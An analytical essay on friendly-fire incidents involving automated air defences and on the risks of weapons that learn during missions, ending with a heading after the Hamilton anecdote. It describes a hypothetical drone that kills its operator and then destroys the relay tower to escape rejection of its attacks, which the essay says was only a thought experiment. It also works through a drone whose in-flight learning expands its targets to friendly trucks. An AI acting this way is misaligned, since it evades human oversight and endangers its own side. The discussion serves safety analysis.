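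They could check this with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a ground station sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The battery sent an encrypted query and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

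The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the known Iraqi threat justified much narrower criteria. The army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace and could reach their headquarters only through another battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, but the crew still launched the missile.

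In the American inquiry, US Central Command emphasized the aircraft's faulty IFF, which it blamed for the misidentification, and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both accounts can be true. A working IFF would have prevented the shooting, and the British board thought a short delay probably would have too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

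Scharre calls this kind of failure "brittleness", in which a machine does exactly what its programmers told it to do in a situation they did not anticipate. The software applied its criteria correctly. The crew were there to supply the common sense it lacked, but they had been trained to defer to the software.

Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reports that he was on a bombing run near Karbala, south of Baghdad. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries, and that the findings took more than 20 months to come out. The Defense Science Board's summary doesn't give the time these operators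 had.

The board found three general shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the crews engaged. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

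Operators also need the skill to use that control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the army admitted that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. The army itself had taught these operators the overconfidence that Lewis warns about.

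### USS Vincennes, 1988

The captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had full control of his weapons when he shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They were civilians, so this was not fratricide, but the case is relevant because the ship's computers had the right data and the crew misread it.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many objects at once and displays them to the crew. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft, and flew towards Vincennes while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. In a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, reconstructs two errors.

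One error concerned the aircraft's identity. A sailor queried the aircraft and received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a different aircraft, because the sailor had set the query to cover the area of the airfield, and that setting did not follow a moving target unless someone adjusted it by hand. The other error concerned altitude. As the aircraft approached, an officer reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, but it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire.

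According to the navy's investigation, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the airliner was destroyed seven minutes after take-off, and the captain had known of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds when he made his decision. The investigators thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the sailors, but the chairman's review gives grounds for also blaming the display. He wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data, and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. But he also recommended redesigning its displays for rapid decisions and looking at ways to show whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending". If sailors must work out a trend from changing numbers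 during a gun battle, some will get it wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, government auditors complained that Aegis's operational tests lacked this kind of stress.

The captain could have saved the airliner by holding his fire, but a more automated ship might still have fired. The chairman doubted that the altitude error was decisive, since an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at the ship and not answering its warnings. He was defending an officer of his own armed forces, and he put most of the blame on Iran. But if he was right about how the situation looked, software with a rule to attack such aircraft would have fired too, even if it had read all the data correctly.

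### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier the carrier had launched its first attack on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook two of the carrier's own jets for Houthi cruise missiles as they were coming in to land, and fired a missile at each. One missile hit its target just after the two aviators ejected, and both survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet and fell into the sea.

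Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was unreliable that night. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). IFF had been failing for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports, at second hand, that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Yet the sailors on watch believed IFF was working and all friendly aircraft had already landed. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and had not helped plan the day's attack.

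A voice call, "Stop shooting at us", reached the strike group at 11.25 p.m. by the investigators' clock. The cruiser had fired both missiles by 11.26, and the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the call. An immediate order might have stopped the second missile, but only a decision not to fire could have saved the first jet. Air Force Times adds that the cruiser had targeted a third jet without firing at it, so the original mistake could have caused more harm than it did.

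Investigators held the captain responsible, and the navy relieved him of command. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites insufficient joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" from the captain's team and poor cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention software. But The War Zone reports that a navy officer told reporters the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

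Gettysburg therefore offers some evidence about software faults that many weapons share. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the fault alone did not make them all fire on their own aircraft. On Gettysburg, it caused harm in combination with a failing data link, a false belief about who was still in the air and a captain under attack. This is reassuring as long as every ship has a crew who might notice that something is wrong. It would be less reassuring for a fleet of identical weapons without crews, because the same combination of conditions could lead all of them to the same decision.

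### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

The South African case most resembles a machine turning on its crew, but it probably had little to do with autonomy. On 12 October 2007, at the army's training centre at Lohatla, eight anti-aircraft guns in a row, 20 metres apart, were firing live ammunition at ground targets. The defence minister told parliament that the crews had set the guns to manual, a mode in which they aim the barrels and clamp them in place (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). The gun on the far right jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left along the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

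Early press accounts were more alarming. In *9 killed in army horror*, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported that a "computerised" gun sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. ITWeb reported that the armed forces were investigating a possible software glitch, although their spokesman already assumed the problem was mechanical.

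The board of inquiry found a mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the minister said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it.

Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the board and the police ruled out software and human negligence. But Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, was sure there had been negligence. His information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. The number of shots is also uncertain, since Engelbrecht gives eight in two seconds.

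On any of these official figures, nobody could have reacted in time once the gun began to turn, even with a stop button. People could have prevented the deaths earlier by inspecting the pins or passing on the warning from abroad. If Young is right, fitting the metal end-stops might also have prevented them.

### Where the faults lay

| Case | Who or what caused the shooting | Main faults | Time to decide or react | Could a person have stopped it? |
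|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew, on the software's classification | Software criteria, training, IFF | About one minute | Yes, probably by waiting |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot operators, after a misclassification | Classification, with exact causes uncertain | Not in the board's summary | Probably, with better information |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain, on his crew's reports | Misreading under stress, display design | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Yes, by holding fire |
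| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain, with failing equipment | Training, IFF, data link | About a minute between the missiles | Yes before launch, perhaps the second missile |
| Lohatla, 2007 | A broken part, while a crew was firing | Mechanics, perhaps missing end-stops | One or two seconds | Not once the gun had begun to turn |

These cases suggest that human approval does not reliably prevent fratricide. People approved the attacks on the Tornado and the two American jets. On Gettysburg, the captain was wrong to approve the attack, given what he could have known. The cases also do not show that machines would do better. A Patriot battery that fired by itself would have used the same broad criteria and would also have received no IFF response from the Tornado, and it might have fired sooner.

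They fit better with Scharre's more modest claim that people limit a failure once it has begun. Dozens of Patriot batteries operated with the same automatic protocols and poor IFF for about a month, and they shot down only two friendly aircraft. But it is impossible to tell how much the operators did to limit the failures. The conditions that caused the software to misidentify aircraft may have been rare, and people did not prevent Lieutenant White's death ten days after the Tornado's crew was killed.

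Better identification would probably have done more for the three aircraft crews than any rule about autonomy, because a person and a program both work from bad information when friendly aircraft don't identify themselves. The Defense Science Board complained in 2005 that there had never been enough resolve to fix IFF problems, and IFF was failing again on Gettysburg nearly twenty years later.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

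Evidence from the war in Ukraine is newer and involves weapons more like those a ban would cover, but it is much weaker. The best-supported recent case is the Russian drone strike at Zaporizhzhia, because investigators could examine recovered parts. The strike confirms that armies now field weapons they cannot call off, but it is not a case of a weapon attacking its own side.

Russia probably did lose the Mi-8 helicopter over the Voronezh region, because the Russian pro-war channels that reported it had no obvious reason to invent a Russian blunder. Their explanation, that a fighter crew mistook the helicopter for a drone, is less certain. If it is right, people made the mistake, although the large number of drone targets in the sky had created the conditions for it. The unverified claim about hackers and the Su-57 fighter is weaker still, because its Ukrainian sources had an interest in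 making it.

Warring parties have good reason to hide their own accidents and to exaggerate the enemy's. Accidents with small drones are also hard to trace, because a drone that strays back over its own side's trenches and explodes leaves little behind, and the survivors may never learn whose it was. A low number of reported cases is therefore poor evidence that such accidents are rare.

### Why the record gives no error rate

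The 2003 Patriot shootings are unusual because we know roughly how many chances there were for a mistake. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units. Two shootings in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. But if the crews fired only at the nine ballistic missiles and the two aircraft, two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the "millions". If there were two million, the low end of that range, the rate was one in a million, a hundredth of the 1 in 10,000 that Scharre imagined for his example.

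All three rates describe the same events, so someone who wants to defend or condemn automation can pick whichever supports their case. A pilot cares most about the rate per flight, while an officer deciding whether to trust a recommendation to fire needs the rate per engagement. The rate per sighting makes the system look safest, partly because it counts aircraft that no crew would have considered shooting at.

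Even the rate per flight is very uncertain, because it rests on two events. By the usual statistical method, two shootings in 41,000 flights are compatible with a true rate between about one in 5,700 and one in 170,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because the method assumes that the events were independent, and both involved the same type of weapon with the same tendencies.

Suppose an army wanted to learn whether human approval halves the risk, from one shooting in 20,000 flights to one in 40,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 per cent significance level, it would need about 940,000 flights with human approval and another 940,000 without. Each group would be 23 times the number of flights in the 2003 invasion. No army will ever get that many flights from war, and conditions would change long before it did.

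Public records also contain too little detail to pool across wars. The full Patriot report is classified, and the Defense Science Board admitted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The navy blacked out many of the conclusions about Gettysburg. Later accounts also contain basic errors. *Incident 445* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, describes the army's Patriot as a navy system. CBS News counted three cases in which Patriot failed to tell friend from enemy, but in the third of the board's incidents, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

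The mistakes that people prevent are even harder to count. When an operator doubts a symbol on the screen and waits, and the aircraft lands safely, there is no wreck to examine. Investigators study cases in which human judgement failed, but rarely those in which it worked, such as when an officer steered a bomb away from a church in Kosovo. Accident reports therefore make human control look worse than it is. They also contain little about successful automation, because an uneventful correct classification attracts no attention either.

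A fair comparison would need records of ordinary operations. For every object a weapon could have attacked, an army would have to log what it was, how the software classified it, what the operator saw and did, and how long that took. The log would have to include enemies that the weapon wrongly failed to attack, since a system could avoid fratricide by never firing. It would also need to record the software version and whether IFF and the data links were working. Otherwise, nobody could separate the effect of automation from that of a broken transponder, or recognise that several accidents had the same cause.

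Militaries could collect much of this without letting a machine fire. They could run the software on crewed ships and batteries without connecting it to the weapons, and record what it would have attacked. The crew and the software would then face the same aircraft with the same sensors, which removes the largest obstacle to comparing them. Months of peacetime traffic would provide many more cases than a war does, and engineers could replay the recordings with IFF switched off or a data link missing, as on the night Gettysburg fired.

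But peacetime traffic includes no enemy trying to deceive the sensors and few crews who fear for their lives, so both error rates would be too low, and not necessarily by the same amount. A recording also can't show how far a failure would have spread. It could show that a program would have fired at a friendly jet, but whether the program would have fired at the next forty depends on how each shot changed the battle and how soon someone stopped it. Scharre's argument rests mainly on this risk of repeated failures, which accident records from crewed systems can't measure for weapons that no one can stop.

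## Weapons that learn or devise new tactics

Trials on a firing range and logs of what a weapon would have attacked are useful only if the army later sends into battle the same weapon it tested. Machine learning can undermine that assumption, because a program that adjusts itself to what it encounters may behave differently on its tenth mission than on its first. Even a program that never changes can do things its designers did not think of. People tend to call both problems "unpredictability", but they have different causes and remedies.

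### Three kinds of novelty

Most software that uses machine learning finishes learning before anyone uses it. Engineers might train a model to identify vehicles using 100,000 labelled pictures. A large set of numbers, called weights, determines how the model turns a picture into an answer, and a training program adjusts the weights whenever the answer is wrong. When the model makes few enough errors, the engineers stop and lock the weights. After that, the same picture produces the same answer every time, unless the designers have added randomness. The model may still make mistakes that nobody can explain, but if it misidentifies a picture in the laboratory, it will misidentify the same picture in combat.

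With in-mission learning, the weapon's software keeps adjusting its weights after launch according to some measure of how well it is doing. Such a measure is hard to find because nobody labels the images on a battlefield, so the software has to use a substitute, such as whether a radar stopped transmitting after a missile hit it. Two weapons that were identical at launch will also become different, since each encounters different conditions.

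A model with locked weights can still produce tactics that nobody foresaw. In reinforcement learning, engineers let a model act in a simulation without showing it the correct moves, award points for the results they want, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. After millions of attempts, the model may settle on a manoeuvre that no pilot has flown. Once the weights are locked, the model stops changing, and anyone who runs it again in the same situation will see the same manoeuvre.

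A fixed model with a memory falls between these cases. Suppose a drone records which of its last ten approaches drew fire and uses that record to choose the next one. It will change its route during the mission while its weights stay the same. Engineers can replay its history to see why it chose a route, but they can't test every possible history. A rule that prohibited only changes to the weights would therefore miss some weapons that adapt in flight.

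### How a drone can learn its way out of its orders

Suppose a commander sends a drone with six missiles to destroy enemy radar trucks inside a marked area until six o'clock. Its software gives each vehicle 6 points for emitting a radar signal, 3 for having the right boxy shape and 1 for having a hot generator alongside. The drone fires at any vehicle that scores 8 or more.

The enemy's crews notice that the drone attacks radars that are transmitting, so they start switching them off. Three crews switch off too late, just after the drone has fired, and its camera detects broken radar antennas in the wreckage. The software records three genuine radars that were silent when the missile struck. It now rates the signal as less reliable and changes the points to 2 for the signal, 4 for the shape and 4 for the generator.

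| Vehicle | Points at launch | Points after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy radar truck, transmitting | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy radar truck, silent | 4 | 8 |
| Friendly repair truck with a generator | 4 | 8 |

The learning has served its purpose, because an enemy radar can no longer escape by going silent. But the drone will now also fire at a friendly repair truck. Nobody changed the order, and the drone is still within its area and time limit, which a map and a clock enforce. The limit on targets had no separate enforcement and existed only in the points, which the software could adjust.

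Drones that share what they learn can spread one bad lesson to the whole fleet within minutes. If each drone learns by itself, the error stays with that drone, but the army then has to check each one as a different weapon.

Learning how to hit a target, such as by aiming further ahead of a moving truck, is generally safer than learning what counts as a target. But a drone that learns to fire from further away, or at trucks parked closer to houses, puts everyone nearby at more risk even though it attacks the same kind of target.

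### Whether approval lapses

The argument for banning weapons that learn during a mission is that an army should use only weapons it has approved, and it approves a particular version based on tests. Once the weapon learns, it becomes a version nobody has tested, so the approval no longer covers it and commanders cannot predict what it will do.

Lundgren and Wood doubt that any army could test such weapons well enough to use them lawfully, and they think a ban in advance is worthwhile. They rely on two articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

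Armies cannot fully test fixed weapons either, as the F-22s' trouble at the date line showed, but tests of a fixed weapon do support a limited conclusion. If 3,000 realistic trials produce no attack on a friendly vehicle, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate in such conditions is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of trials). This reasoning works only if the trials sample the behaviour of the weapon that will fly. Once the drone has changed its points, the trials no longer measure its behaviour, and running more of them on the old version would not help.

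In practice, many armies have no approval that could lapse. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 states have joined the protocol but cites a 2019 article saying that fewer than 20 were known to review new weapons. The United States has not joined but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they are.

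Buchan also argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" under Article 36, and so needs another review, only after a material change. On his reading, software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He concludes that states need not review AI weapons continuously, although Australia's defence department and some scholars favour reviews throughout a weapon's life.

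This test is sensible when engineers make the changes, because they know what they altered and can ask a lawyer whether it matters. When a drone alters itself in flight, no engineer is there to make that check. Small changes can also add up. Cutting the points for a radar signal from 6 to 2 was plainly material, but the software could have done it in forty steps of 0.1, none of which would look important on its own. Reviewers would have to compare each version with the one they originally approved, rather than with the one before it.

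Reviewers could instead approve, before launch, everything the weapon might learn until the next review. This would preserve the preventive purpose of Article 36, whereas an inspector who examined the drone after each battle might discover the new rule only after the drone had destroyed the repair truck. But reviewers can give this approval only if they know the limits of what the weapon can learn.

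Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. If experts cannot show that an AI weapon is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan would let reviewers confine it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. They would reject it if no such condition was feasible and sufficient. Constant human control would defeat the purpose of many learning weapons, which armies would want mainly for places that a radio link cannot reach.

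Some of the doubts apply equally to fixed models, so a ban on in-mission learning would not resolve them. Buchan warns that if a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians well in tests but nobody can explain how, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". According to *The Law and LAWS*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, many of the technical experts at a May 2025 symposium acknowledged that they do not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons will reach lethal decisions.

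### The French committee's conditions

The ethics committee of the French defence ministry rejects rule-changing weapons outright but is more lenient about learning, though it gives three reasons for caution. People may mistrust a system that selects targets for reasons they cannot understand. A system that learns during a mission may start to behave in unwanted ways outside its framework of use unless someone controls what it learns. And a weapon may acquire abilities that its commanders do not plan to use and its crews have not trained for. Even if every change is an improvement, a crew may be supervising a different weapon from the one it trained on a few days earlier.

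Yet the committee does not forbid learning during a mission. Its guideline is only that the conditions for continuous learning during a mission "should be clearly specified". In the accompanying text, the committee says machine learning should be kept for offline use so that people retain control over the data and the changes, but it gives this as an example of a development guideline. It even allows that partially autonomous weapons, which it finds acceptable, may carry software that can change their own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission. It says the chain of command still prevails in that case.

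The committee objects to weapons that change their own rules, but it can consistently accept one that does so only within the framework set by its commanders. The drone's software, however, could not detect that it had left the framework. By its own measure, it was still hunting radars and had become better at it. A requirement to ask the chain of command before leaving the framework is useless if the weapon does not detect that it is leaving.

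A later document, the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, comes closer to a solution. It limits each AI system to clearly defined uses for which people have tested and approved it, and calls for repeated checks as the system changes, at a frequency that depends on the stakes. For a weapon that changes every few minutes and could kill friendly troops, this principle would seem to require more frequent checks than anyone could carry out. The committee does not draw that conclusion, but such a requirement would effectively ban the weapon.

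### Enemies who change their tactics

Locking a weapon's weights stops it from learning as the enemy changes tactics. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, describes a scenario from the same symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons' sensors no longer recognise them. The army needs new software, and the enemy will soon have another trick. The officers think such updates must sometimes take hours, not weeks or months, and they point to Ukraine, where each side responds quickly to the other's innovations.

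A weapon that cannot adapt may also endanger its own side, even if it is unchanged since its last test. It might miss disguised tanks, which then overrun the troops it was protecting, or it might repeat a known mistake.

The officers' main complaint is about centralised legal review. Under US Army rules, a weapon loses its legal approval if soldiers substantially change its intended use or expected effects, and a central office must review it again. According to the Lieber Institute article, relying on this one office creates a bottleneck, and it cannot keep up with changes at the front. The officers suggest that lawyers in combat units could make the first assessment, that theatre commanders could approve changes to a weapon whose basic version had passed a central review, or that a central board could fast-track urgent cases. They also want the army to decide when retraining a system on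 new enemy tactics counts as a substantial change.

Local review would be faster, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would always have the technical knowledge to judge complex AI, or access to experts who do. A brigade's lawyer could probably tell whether an update was meant to change the kind of target, but an engineer would have to run tests to find out whether it had done so by accident, as with the repair truck.

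The case for fast updates is persuasive, but it mostly supports having people retrain weapons quickly. Learning during a mission helps only if the weapon cannot wait for that retraining. A munition that flies for 20 minutes usually doesn't need to learn in flight, because people can update the software before the next one is launched. An underwater drone that patrols for six weeks without surfacing cannot receive updates, and its model may be out of date by the second week. The need for in-mission learning is therefore greatest on long missions without communications, when nobody can check what the weapon has learned or call it back.

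### Ways to limit learning

An army can restrict its weapons to learning between missions. The drones record what they see, engineers decide which recordings to use, and every drone receives the same new version once that version passes its tests. An engineer could then have noticed that the three silent radars had gone quiet only after the drone fired, and excluded those recordings. This method is slower, and a drone that explodes on its target has to transmit its recordings before it hits. An enemy could still try to deceive the weapons by corrupting the recordings over several weeks, but people would have a chance to notice.

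The time needed to test each new version depends on the kind of test. At one second each, 3,000 simulated trials take 50 minutes, while the same number of live trials at ten a day would take 300 days. Frequent updates will therefore be tested mainly in simulation, with a few live trials as a check, and the results will be only as reliable as the simulation. The old trials also don't include new disguises, such as tyres on tanks, so engineers have to invent trials for each new trick. Otherwise, the tests will show only that the update has not spoiled anything else. If testing takes two days and the enemy changes its disguise every three, each update is useful for only one day, and commanders will be tempted to skip the tests.

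Another approach is to put fixed limits on the part that learns. A separate, simple program checks each attack that the learning part proposes and blocks it if it breaks a rule that the learning part cannot change. The drone's rule could be to fire only at vehicles that have transmitted within the past hour, which would allow it to attack the radar truck but not the repair truck. This is better than a rule against firing at any vehicle that is not transmitting at that moment, which would also protect the repair truck but would let every silent radar escape. If the enemy discovers the one-hour rule, its crews can escape by staying silent for an hour, but they will not be tracking aircraft during that time.

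The better rule works because it supplies information that the points lacked. A silent radar truck and a repair truck are identical in shape and generator, so a weapon could not have learned to tell them apart from those two features alone. Fixed limits have the same weakness when the sensors cannot detect the difference that matters. They work well for areas, times and numbers of shots, but less well for a rule such as "spare soldiers who are surrendering".

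Designers could also let the software learn new reasons to hold fire but no new reasons to shoot. A wrong lesson would then usually make the drone less useful without expanding the range of vehicles it may attack. An enemy might exploit this by teaching the drone to ignore tanks, and troops relying on it could still die as a result.

Returning to an earlier version helps mainly if it happens routinely. Nobody may notice a bad lesson until the drone has acted on it, and restoring the earlier version cannot undo a shot. But if every mission starts from the approved version, errors cannot accumulate across missions, and reviewers need only check how far the software could drift in a single flight. Suppose the drone starts each mission with 6, 3 and 1 points and may change each figure by no more than 1. The repair truck can never score more than 6, so a reviewer knows before launch that the drone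 will not fire at it. The silent radar truck can't score more than 6 either, so the limit also removes the benefit of learning.

Such simple calculations are not possible for real models, which may have millions of weights. Small changes to many of those weights can turn one answer into another, so a separate check on each proposed attack gives more assurance than a limit on how far the weights may change. The check must be simple enough to test thoroughly, and the learning part of the system must be unable to rewrite it.

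Retraining weapons between missions, with tests and fixed outer limits, weakens the argument for a complete ban on learning, because it meets most of the military need while keeping people in charge of what the weapon learns. The argument for a ban remains strong for a weapon that changes its criteria for identifying targets during a mission with no independent check. A weapon that learns to steer in a crosswind raises few of the same concerns.

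### AlphaDogfight and its successors

In the best-known example of a machine fighting in a way pilots would not, the machine did not learn during the mission. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which eight companies' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. The program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated the others and then beat an experienced air force pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

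The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* (2020) describes how the machine turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots in training are normally forbidden to pass within 500 feet of each other or attack from directly in front. These rules prevent accidents and also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine.

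Aviation Week's *DARPA* (2020) reports that Heron trained the program for about five weeks in billions of simulated fights against a "league" of 102 other programs. The organisers did not let the programs learn during the trial events, but the pilot, call sign Banger, learned as he fought. In the fifth fight he took the combat down to the minimum altitude, where the program might crash. This would have been a good tactic earlier in the contest, when Heron's programs broke the altitude limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had worked on this weakness before the final. A fixed model that engineers had retrained between rounds thus beat an opponent who adapted during the fight, though five simulated fights are very little evidence.

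The simulation suited the head-on tactic. It did not enforce the 500-foot rule, and it gave the program the exact position and movement of both aircraft. The program scored hits by holding a narrow cone, 3,000 feet long, on its opponent, without firing a gun. Banger said that training rules had given him habits the program could exploit. If a simulation deducts no points for flying through debris, its scoring does not teach a program to avoid it. The tactic may therefore have suited the simulation but be a poor choice in a real fight. Engineers who notice such a difference can change the scoring and retrain the program before anyone puts it in an aircraft.

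Similar programs have since flown real aircraft. In 2025 a Swedish Gripen E fighter gave control to Centaur, a program from the defence company Helsing (2025), which flew manoeuvres against another Gripen and signalled the pilot when to fire. Breaking Defense reports three flights in May and June. The scenarios were beyond visual range, where pilots use radar and missiles to fight opponents too far away to see. Helsing uses self-play, in which a program improves by fighting versions of itself. GovCon Exec relays the company's claims of more than 500,000 flight hours of training and of "creative decision-making", which buyers should treat as advertising until someone independent has confirmed them. Saab, which makes the Gripen, has also flown its own simulator-trained program, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*.

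American tests have begun to remove the artificial advantage of perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI-controlled X-62, an experimental jet based on the F-16, used data from a real infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of a live aircraft in eight flights. Integrating the programs with the jet and testing them on the ground took three months, which the company presents as fast. Updating a program already in service should be quicker, but three months is far longer than the hours the two army officers have in mind.

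In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program was flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that a test pilot stays in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch. By September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) was describing AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

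These flights show that learned flying skills can transfer from simulation to a real aircraft. They are weaker evidence about tactics that might endanger friendly forces. The reports come largely from the organisations that built or paid for the programs, the F-16's pilot could intervene at any moment, and a test against one target aircraft gives the program little opportunity to harm anyone else. An unexpected tactic could matter more beyond visual range, where the program may be choosing among distant radar contacts, some of them friendly. On the Gripen, Centaur gave the command to fire, but the pilot still had to act on it.

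### Surprising the enemy without surprising the commander

Armies want weapons that their own commanders can predict but the enemy cannot. These aims conflict less than they seem to, partly because a good tactic may not need surprise. Banger had watched Heron's earlier fights and knew that the program would come straight at him. The Center for Public Integrity reports that he tried to evade it but lost all five fights without firing a shot. The program won through precision. A commander who had watched the same fights could have predicted the tactic equally well, without giving up any advantage.

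When a weapon does need surprise, its commander can approve a set of actions and leave the choice among them to chance. Suppose a drone can reach its target by five routes, and the enemy can guard only one but stops every drone that takes it. A drone that uses the same route every night will be stopped once the enemy notices, while one that chooses at random will get through four times in five. The commander does not know which route the drone will take tonight, but he has approved all five and kept his troops away from them. If his helicopter crews need to know the route, a computer can make the random choice before launch and tell them.

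An army can also rehearse with a fixed model, running the program a million times to find strange manoeuvres and approve or discard them. The enemy sees only the few that occur in battle, so the army can predict its own weapons' tactics while keeping them secret. This advantage shrinks if the enemy captures a working copy. Weapons that learned in flight would soon differ from the captured copy, which is a real advantage, but regular updates between missions would achieve much the same.

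Rehearsal has to include the people and aircraft the weapon will fight alongside. A program trained only in duels has had no reason to learn to keep clear of friendly aircraft. It might fly its head-on attack when a crewed friendly jet is 300 feet behind the target, and either hit the jet or force it to swerve. The commander needs to know how the weapon will attack as well as what it will attack, because its tactics can kill his own side even when the target, area and time are all within his orders. Banger told Aviation Week that he would "love" an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shot for him, but he was imagining combat against a single enemy.

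If a weapon devises a new tactic during a mission, its own side has no chance to rehearse it. The commander first sees the tactic when the enemy does, and a friendly pilot nearby may have less warning than either of them.

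## General-purpose AI models in weapons

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that attacked its own side. The drone's task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator approved or rejected each attack. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, and it killed the operator because the rejections kept it from earning them. After its trainers began to deduct points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

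No such simulation took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton later told the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he "mis-spoke" and that the scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An air force spokeswoman also denied that the service had run such a simulation. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and said the air force would not need to run the experiment to realise that.

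### What the drone story illustrates

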